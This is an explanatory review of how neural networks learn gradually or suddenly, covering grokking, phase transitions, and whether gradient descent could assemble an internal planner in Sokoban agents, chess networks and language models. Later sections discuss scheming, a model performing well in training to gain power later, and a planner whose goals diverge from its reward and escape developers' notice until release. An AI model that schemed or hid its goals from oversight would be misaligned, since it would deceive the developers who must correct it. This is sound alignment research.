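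A steep fall in test loss means that the network's outputs on new examples changed quickly. The parts of the network that produce those outputs may still have grown smoothly. Their effect can appear suddenly because the network multiplies them together, or because a memorising circuit that had masked their effect shrinks. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences, and the sharp change came from their combined effect. They conclude that the choice of score explains some, but not all, reported jumps between model sizes, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures during single training runs.

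### Phase transitions

Some physicists and mathematicians describe these jumps as true phase transitions, like water freezing. Their theories are usually about something other than the path of a single training run, so they don't necessarily rule out gradual progress during one.

In Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory, the solution with the smallest total squared weight switches abruptly at a critical dataset size, even though the minimum itself changes continuously. Suppose that memorising requires a total squared weight of 0.2 per training example, while a general rule requires 100 regardless of the number of examples. With 490 examples, memorising requires 98, which is less than the rule. With 510, it would require 102, so the rule now requires less. The minimum has risen only from 98 to 100, but the solution that achieves it has switched completely. Physicists call this kind of switch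 a first-order transition. In a second-order transition, the preferred state changes continuously from the critical point onwards, as when a cooling magnet gains strength from zero.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed a one-layer transformer that has to output, at each position, the token before it. This is the job of the previous-token head that Howe tracked. They calculated the most probable attention pattern for a given amount of training data, based on how well each pattern fits the data and how many weight settings produce it. With softmax attention, the most probable pattern stayed close to uniform up to about 300 training sequences, then jumped to copying. The loss fell abruptly at the same point.

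With linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the network went through a second-order transition to even attention and then moved gradually towards copying as the data increased. Lavie and colleagues confirmed both patterns by sampling from the theoretical distribution and by ordinary training with Adam. So the type of attention affects whether a sudden switch occurs.

These results are compatible with a continuous path through training, because the graph shows how the outcome varies with the amount of data, and each point is a different trained network. Lavie and colleagues define the preferred pattern separately from whether an optimiser reaches it. They also note that training doesn't follow the slope of their theoretical landscape, because the updates act on the weights. A network trained on slightly more than 300 sequences can still reach the copying pattern by small steps.

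In the solvable model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, a sharp boundary separates the settings that produce grokking from those that don't. Within a run, however, the delay comes from some processes being much slower than others, which the paper compares to chemical reactions with fast and slow stages.

A phase transition would conflict with gradual progress if the network got stuck at its old solution. Near a first-order transition, that solution can remain a local minimum, meaning that every small change away from it raises the loss. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point for the same reason, until a disturbance makes it freeze. The network would then have no downhill route to the better solution and would need random noise to push it through the region of higher loss in between. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* cites a similar account of grokking.

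The best-studied cases don't fit that account well. Barak and colleagues' parity runs included none of the very early successes that rare random escapes would produce, and excluded loss rose steadily in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Each point in Lavie and colleagues' landscape of attention patterns summarises a great many weight settings, so a barrier in that landscape needn't be a barrier for the weights. Barriers remain possible in other networks, particularly where three or more small factors have to grow together against weight decay.

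Gradual development can also occur without any descent through weight space. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports grokking of modular arithmetic in kernel machines, which predict the answer for a new input by comparing it with each training example. The procedure alternates between fitting the kernel machine and changing how it compares inputs. For the second step, it works out how sensitive the fitted function f is to each part of the input, and averages this over the n training examples:

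$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

The next round uses M to give more weight to the features that mattered most. After several rounds, test accuracy rose rapidly from near zero to 100%. Meanwhile, M had gradually developed a block-circulant structure, where each row of a block is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Modular arithmetic wraps around in the same way, and neural networks that solve the same problems also learn similar features.

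These results support the idea that useful features can form gradually before a sudden jump, and that this doesn't depend on anything specific to neural networks. But the procedure updates its features with a fixed formula, not by gradient descent on a loss, so steady growth in a progress measure doesn't by itself show that each stage lowered the loss.

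## Whether small steps could assemble an internal planner

Each circuit that researchers have followed through training computes one fixed function, such as a parity or a remainder. An internal planner would be more general, because it would compare possible futures before choosing an output. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained system that pursues a goal through this kind of internal reasoning. Its goal might differ from the one its developers intended, so people concerned with AI safety have debated whether gradient descent could build such a system through small changes.

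### How a planner might replace memorised behaviour

In December 2022, the LessWrong user orthonormal applied the work on grokking to this question in *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*. The argument starts with an agent that has memorised the best action for every situation in a complex environment. A planner that works out good actions from the environment's regularities could be much simpler than this list. At first, the planner might find the right action only in a few straightforward situations. If it handled those, the network could drop their memorised actions without losing reward. A better planner would match the memorised actions in more situations and take those over too.

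The post's condition for the first takeover is that the memorised behaviour must be more complex than the planner plus a rule for recognising the situations it handles. With n situations that each cost m to memorise, a planner of complexity P and a rule of complexity R, this becomes

$$nm>P+R$$

If m is 1, P is 100 and R is 5, the planner has to replace more than 105 memorised actions before it makes the network simpler. After that, each new group of situations needs only another rule, so using the planner for any group of more than five simplifies the network further. This explains why an established planner might spread quickly. It explains less convincingly how a planner would get started, because the first few easy cases would have to offset the complexity of the whole planner.

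The inequality also compares finished networks, whereas gradient descent responds only to whether a slightly stronger planner would help now. Kokotajlo's question about the modular addition circuit raised the same problem. Weight decay can shrink a circuit with three weak parts even if the finished circuit would have a smaller weight penalty than memorising. Even if a planner is simpler, as the post claims, its conclusion that training would find one could therefore be wrong.

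A commenter, LawrenceC, replied that the grokking work doesn't provide a mechanism for this, because the set-ups that produce grokking differ materially from the training of language models. But LawrenceC thought grokking hints at something more fundamental, which is that simple, general solutions often exist but require many components of the network to align, and that weight decay and other training biases favour these solutions once there is enough data. This reply keeps the post's expectation that training favours simple mechanisms, but a planner is hard to start because many components need to align.

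The post also considers a planner that forms early, while the loss is still falling, as one of many small, overlapping jumps. This version doesn't require the network to have memorised its training data, so the difference in set-ups is a weaker objection to it. But it depends on Nanda and Lieberum's conjecture that smooth loss curves hide many jumps. The best evidence for that conjecture is about individual predictions, not circuits.

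Some researchers describe deep learning as a whole in similar terms, as a search for simple programs that explain the data. They think gradient descent builds a program gradually instead of enumerating complete candidates. Because a network's behaviour changes smoothly with its weights, there is no exact point at which it acquires a new subroutine, so half-built programs must exist along the way. But a half-built program may not perform better than none. Supporters of this view acknowledge that they can't yet explain how gradient descent, which uses only local information, finds simple programs so efficiently.

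### The objection that every step has to pay

The main opposing argument comes from a discussion of scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, asks whether training could turn an ordinary model into a schemer. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the version of gradient descent that works from batches of examples.

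Carlsmith discusses an example from Hubinger (2022) in which training changes a model's goal from collecting gold coins within the current episode (a single run of its task) to collecting them over all time. The new goal gives the model a reason to earn high reward deliberately, since training is then less likely to alter the goal before the model can act on it. Although the change can be described as just removing a time limit, gradient descent has to make it through tiny adjustments to the weights, each of which raises the reward, rather than "hop" from one goal to the other. It isn't clear that a slightly longer time horizon would earn slightly more reward.

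An invented calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose that the model gives coins collected after the episode a weight γ, compared with 1 for coins collected now, and that seeking high reward costs it 10 coins now but secures 100 later. If it always takes the better option, it seeks reward only when 100γ is greater than 10. Raising γ from 0 to 0.09 changes nothing about its behaviour, so there is no gradient to follow. Now suppose that it seeks reward with a probability that rises smoothly:

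$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,10-100\gamma}}$$

The probability is 0.005% when γ is 0, 0.7% when γ is 0.05, and 50% when γ is 0.1. The slope at γ = 0 is about 5,500 times smaller than at γ = 0.1, but it still points toward larger γ. Noise in each batch, or any pressure to keep γ small, could prevent such a slight slope from steering training. The calculation also assumes that the network stores its time horizon as one adjustable number, which may be false.

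The gold-coin example is about a change of goals in a model that can already plan. Carlsmith comes closer to the question of how a planner forms. He notes that the task becomes even harder if training must also build new machinery for the reasoning that scheming requires.

Carlsmith considers the need for incremental steps a relatively strong objection, but doesn't claim that it is decisive. A network has so many weights that training may "find a way" through small changes that we can't easily picture. The parity experiments give this possibility some support, since the gradient pointed towards the right weights even though partly correct guesses were worthless. The path-star task provides some evidence against it, because networks usually failed to learn a chain of lookups when no single lookup helped on its own.

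### Which parts of a planner would pay alone

A planner needs a model of where each action leads, a way to rate those outcomes, and a way to choose an action by comparing the ratings. For each part, we can ask whether it would lower the loss in a network that lacked the other two.

A language model would clearly benefit from representing the consequences of actions, because text often describes what happens after someone acts. A network that represents the effects of a chess move or a broken promise will predict the next words better, even if it never uses that knowledge to choose anything. The benefit is less direct in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts the weights to increase the agent's reward. Predicting an action's effects increases reward only if the prediction influences what the agent does.

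Ratings can be useful on their own in both settings. Predicting a review or a game commentary requires some sense of how well things went. Many reinforcement learning methods also train the agent to estimate how much reward it will collect from its current situation, and include errors in this estimate in the loss. A planner must also apply its ratings to situations that haven't happened.

Of a planner's parts, the comparison of options is the least useful on its own. However, any network that chooses among several outputs already has a simple version of it, because it scores the outputs and favours the highest. It still lacks a connection from ratings of imagined outcomes to those scores, and that connection is useless until there are imagined outcomes to rate.

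Under the growth law for multiplied weights, a planner would form much faster if some of its parts already existed. Suppose its effect on the output is the product of the strengths of three parts, all small at first. If one part is instead already at full strength because it helps with something else, only two still have to grow, which in the earlier example cut the wait from about 98 units of time to 3.5. Real parts aren't single numbers, but the calculation suggests that the difficulty of building a planner depends less on how many parts it has than on how many must start from nothing.

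Alternatively, the planner could be complete from early on but very weak. Looking one step ahead requires all three parts, though only in a crude form. If looking one step ahead already helps in easy situations, training can strengthen the same parts until the planner looks further ahead. The best evidence for this route comes from a puzzle game.

### A planner inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone. "Model-free" means the designers gave the agent neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. Its network applies the same weights at every square of the grid, carries an internal state from one step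 to the next, and performs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move.

They counted the agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To look for plans, they used probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal state. One probe was trained to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter a given square, if it entered at all. In the network's last layer, this probe had an F1 score of about 0.8 for each direction. F1 balances false alarms against misses and has a maximum of 1. A probe given only what was on the square scored zero for three directions and 0.23 for the fourth.

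Across the whole grid, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when they led to a dead end or sent two boxes to the same target. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the represented plans. In levels with a short path and a long path, they added signals that marked the short path as unused and the long path as planned. The agent then took the long path in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer they altered. The same change to box routes succeeded in 56% to 81% of trials. Random signals of similar size were much less successful on average.

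Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the internals of a similar network. Its internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. In 59 of them, a high value on a square meant that a box or the agent would later move from there in a particular direction. When the team erased what these path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

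The connections between path channels correspond fairly well to the parts of a planner. Small blocks of weights, called kernels, extend a planned route by one square in the direction of movement, which amounts to a partial model of what each move does. Other kernels let a route turn a corner. Targets add positive signals and obstacles add negative ones. The kernels pass both along the route, so an obstacle at the end can cancel the squares leading to it. When two routes for a box conflict, each suppresses the other and the stronger one stays active. To test this, the team removed the connections between the two directions on a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks trained from different random starts.

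This design makes it easier to see how a planner could grow gradually. In a simplified version, each use of a kernel passes on a fixed share r of the signal, so a share $r^n$ remains after n squares. If the route has an effect as long as at least 10% of the signal remains, its reach depends on r as follows:

| Share passed on at each square | Longest usable route, in squares |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
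| 0.7 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 21 |

A weak kernel would help only with boxes close to their targets. Strengthening it would allow longer routes, and each increase could earn more reward without any new mechanism. The numbers are only illustrative, because the real network includes steps that limit and reshape the signal. But one experiment supports the general idea that kernel strength determines plan length. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards could then solve a 40 × 40 level.

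The game's rewards also provide intermediate steps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) list them in an earlier paper on the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*: 1 for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a penalty of 0.1 per move. An agent that can plan a route for only one box still earns something, whereas it would usually earn nothing if the only reward were for finishing.

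The agent's reward estimate may supply another step. The 2025 paper suggests that the network probably makes this estimate by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, representing a route could lower the loss by improving the estimate, even before the route influenced any move. No experiment has tested whether this helped the planner form.

### What the training checkpoints show

Most researchers who study planning in networks examine only the finished model. Bush and colleagues also examined their agent after every million game steps for the first 50 million of 250 million. At each checkpoint, they fitted new probes for the planned movements of the agent and the boxes. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when forced to stand still for five steps before its first move. The pause gives the agent fifteen extra ticks of computation,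 which should help a planner more than an agent that relies on fixed reactions.

The representations of future movement developed mostly at the start of training and were still improving slightly after 50 million steps. The agent gained more from waiting at checkpoints where the probes did better, and the gain became reliable only once the representations were fairly well formed. At about the same point in training, the plans started getting more accurate over the fifteen extra ticks.

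This is some evidence that the planner developed in stages that improved performance. Unlike the modular addition circuit, it doesn't seem to have grown for a long time before affecting performance. But the probes predict what the agent will do, so their scores could have risen partly because its behaviour became more regular. The experiments that altered the plans used only the finished agent. The team also didn't track the planner's parts separately, so we don't know whether the network could extend routes before it could choose between them, or whether both abilities improved together.

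Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) covered more of training, comparing the share of levels solved after eight waiting steps with the share solved after none. Most of the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. It then stayed flat on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The team suspects that the network got better at judging when to take extra time without being made to wait. The decline therefore need not mean that the planner was getting weaker.

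The agent sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its reward by 0.1. On hard levels, its plans at the start of these circles were worse than at comparable moments, with an F1 score of 51% instead of 68%, but they then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. Circling helps only if the extra time improves the plan, so it seems to be a further small step that training can reward once a planner exists.

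These results come from networks that suit the task unusually well. A network that applies the same weights everywhere can learn to extend a route on one square and use the skill on all the others, and its repeated ticks give it time to do so. The designers therefore supplied some of the structure that a general-purpose network would have to learn. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design, and in a version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

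### Chess and language models

For other systems, the evidence covers fewer parts of a planner and says almost nothing about training:

| System | Representation of the future | Ratings | Comparison of options | Evidence about training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agents | Routes for boxes and the agent | Positive and negative signals along routes | Stronger routes suppress weaker ones | Checkpoints, but not for each part |
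| Chess network | Later moves in one line of play | Not shown | Not tested | None |
| Language models | A later word or rhyme | Not shown | Not shown | Mostly comparisons between sizes |

The chess network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine that combines a network with an explicit search over moves. Researchers have studied the network without the search. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It takes a single board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports correlational and causal evidence that the network takes later moves into account in complicated positions. The researchers followed only one line of play in each position and didn't test whether the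 network compares several. They also say that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

The best-known example of planning in a language model is a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the next line with "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's internal features for "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. The model had evidently represented the rhyme before reaching it, and the representation affected the words leading up to it. This is a plan in a limited sense, since the experiment doesn't show the model rating several possible endings.

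Reading a future word from a model's internal state is weaker evidence of planning than changing that state and observing the effect on the output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that a probe could predict the future outputs of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although this task requires no planning. They therefore require a representation of a future word to cause the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a suitable lead-up to it (backward planning).

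Researchers tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on short sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", so a model can choose reliably between "a" and "an" only if it already represents something about the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". The middle sizes did better, and the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The researchers also found features for the planned noun. Removing these features made the models worse at the "an" cases they had gotten right. Amplifying them fivefold corrected many of the wrong answers, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed without amplification.

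A representation of "accountant" can lower a model's loss before the model uses it to choose an article, because the model will soon have to predict that word anyway. Once the representation exists, connecting it to the choice between "a" and "an" lowers the loss a little further. Backward planning would then be the second small step. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning develops faster than backward planning as models get larger, which fits this account. But they compared only fully trained models, so the pattern can't show which ability came first during training.

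Planning further ahead was much weaker. When completing rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but even they didn't adapt the start of the line to suit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters from three families, and reports that information about the coming rhyme is easier to read at the line break in larger models. The signal's strength and the layers where it appears vary considerably between families.

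*What's the plan?* (2026) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Its measures of planning in rhymes and question answering rose with model size and with instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The instruction-tuning result compares two points in a model's development, with a great deal of training in between. None of these language-model studies followed a planning mechanism through a series of checkpoints, so they don't show whether it grew steadily or appeared in a jump.

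### Which goal the planner would have

Even if training can assemble a planner through small steps that each lower the loss, that doesn't determine the planner's goals. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* argues that training selects a planner only for matching the best actions in training, so its preferences in other situations are "arbitrary". Two planners with different goals can behave identically on every training example and so have the same loss.

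The Sokoban agent is a harmless example. Its rewards include a penalty for every move, so it should assign lower values to longer routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels don't depend on length. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because its planner extends routes a few squares at a time and the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser whose learned values differ from its training reward.

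The planner also ran when no reward was possible. Bush and colleagues gave the network levels with boxes and targets but no player, and it still formed routes between the boxes and targets, though it sometimes lost these routes after many steps. Its working goal seems to be connecting boxes with targets, which normally leads to reward.

The learned goal is close to the reward, and the two rarely conflict in ordinary levels, so "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the difference between them. Carlsmith gives a general reason to expect some closeness. If a model trained to collect gold coins has learned to collect round gold objects instead, the easiest correction may be towards gold coins, since training rewards that goal directly. On the other hand, so many long-term goals could motivate scheming that one of them may be close to almost any starting point. The Sokoban results can't show which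 consideration matters more, because the agent has no knowledge of its own training and no long-term goals.

How the parts formed could also influence the planner's goal. Ratings that began as estimates of reward would start out close to what the developers measured. A language model learns to predict the judgements of many people, so a planner whose ratings came from that knowledge could end up with any of a wide range of goals. Both possibilities are speculative, and researchers haven't compared them experimentally.

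### Whether developers would notice

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* describes a scenario in which the developers never see the planner. It forms inside one hard-to-interpret part of a large model and improves the model's performance there, while the system as a whole doesn't appear to have general intelligence. The planner starts to behave differently only after the developers release the product.

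An internal planner would be easier to overlook in one respect if it formed gradually. If each part reduces the loss a little as it forms, the loss keeps falling without a jump that developers might notice. If the parts reduce the loss only once they work together, there may be a visible jump, but by then the planner already works. In both cases, developers would have to look inside the model or test it for signs of planning.

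Inspecting a network's internals can give the wrong answer even when the network is small. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their 1.29-million-parameter Sokoban network didn't search by generating several plans and choosing the best. They had looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. A 2025 analysis of the same network, by an overlapping team, identified the competing routes and the connections that select between them. The network was comparing plans in a form that the earlier probes weren't designed to detect.

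The objection about hindsight applies here too. The Sokoban researchers knew which game the agent played and could guess that it might represent the movements of boxes, but developers of a general model wouldn't know in advance which actions or outcomes a planner might represent. They could test whether the model benefits from extra thinking time, which requires less knowledge of its internals. In Sokoban, this benefit appeared alongside the plans, but it later declined on medium-difficulty levels, so a small benefit wouldn't rule out a planner. Reading a language model's written reasoning can't replace these tests, because the planning that Hanna and Ameisen study happens without the model writing it down.

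The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already had features for the planned word, although they often chose the wrong article. Researchers who knew what to look for could have found part of the mechanism in these models, which suggests one way to get some warning before a model performs well on the task. To learn how much warning this would give during a single training run, researchers would need to apply the same tests to a series of its checkpoints.
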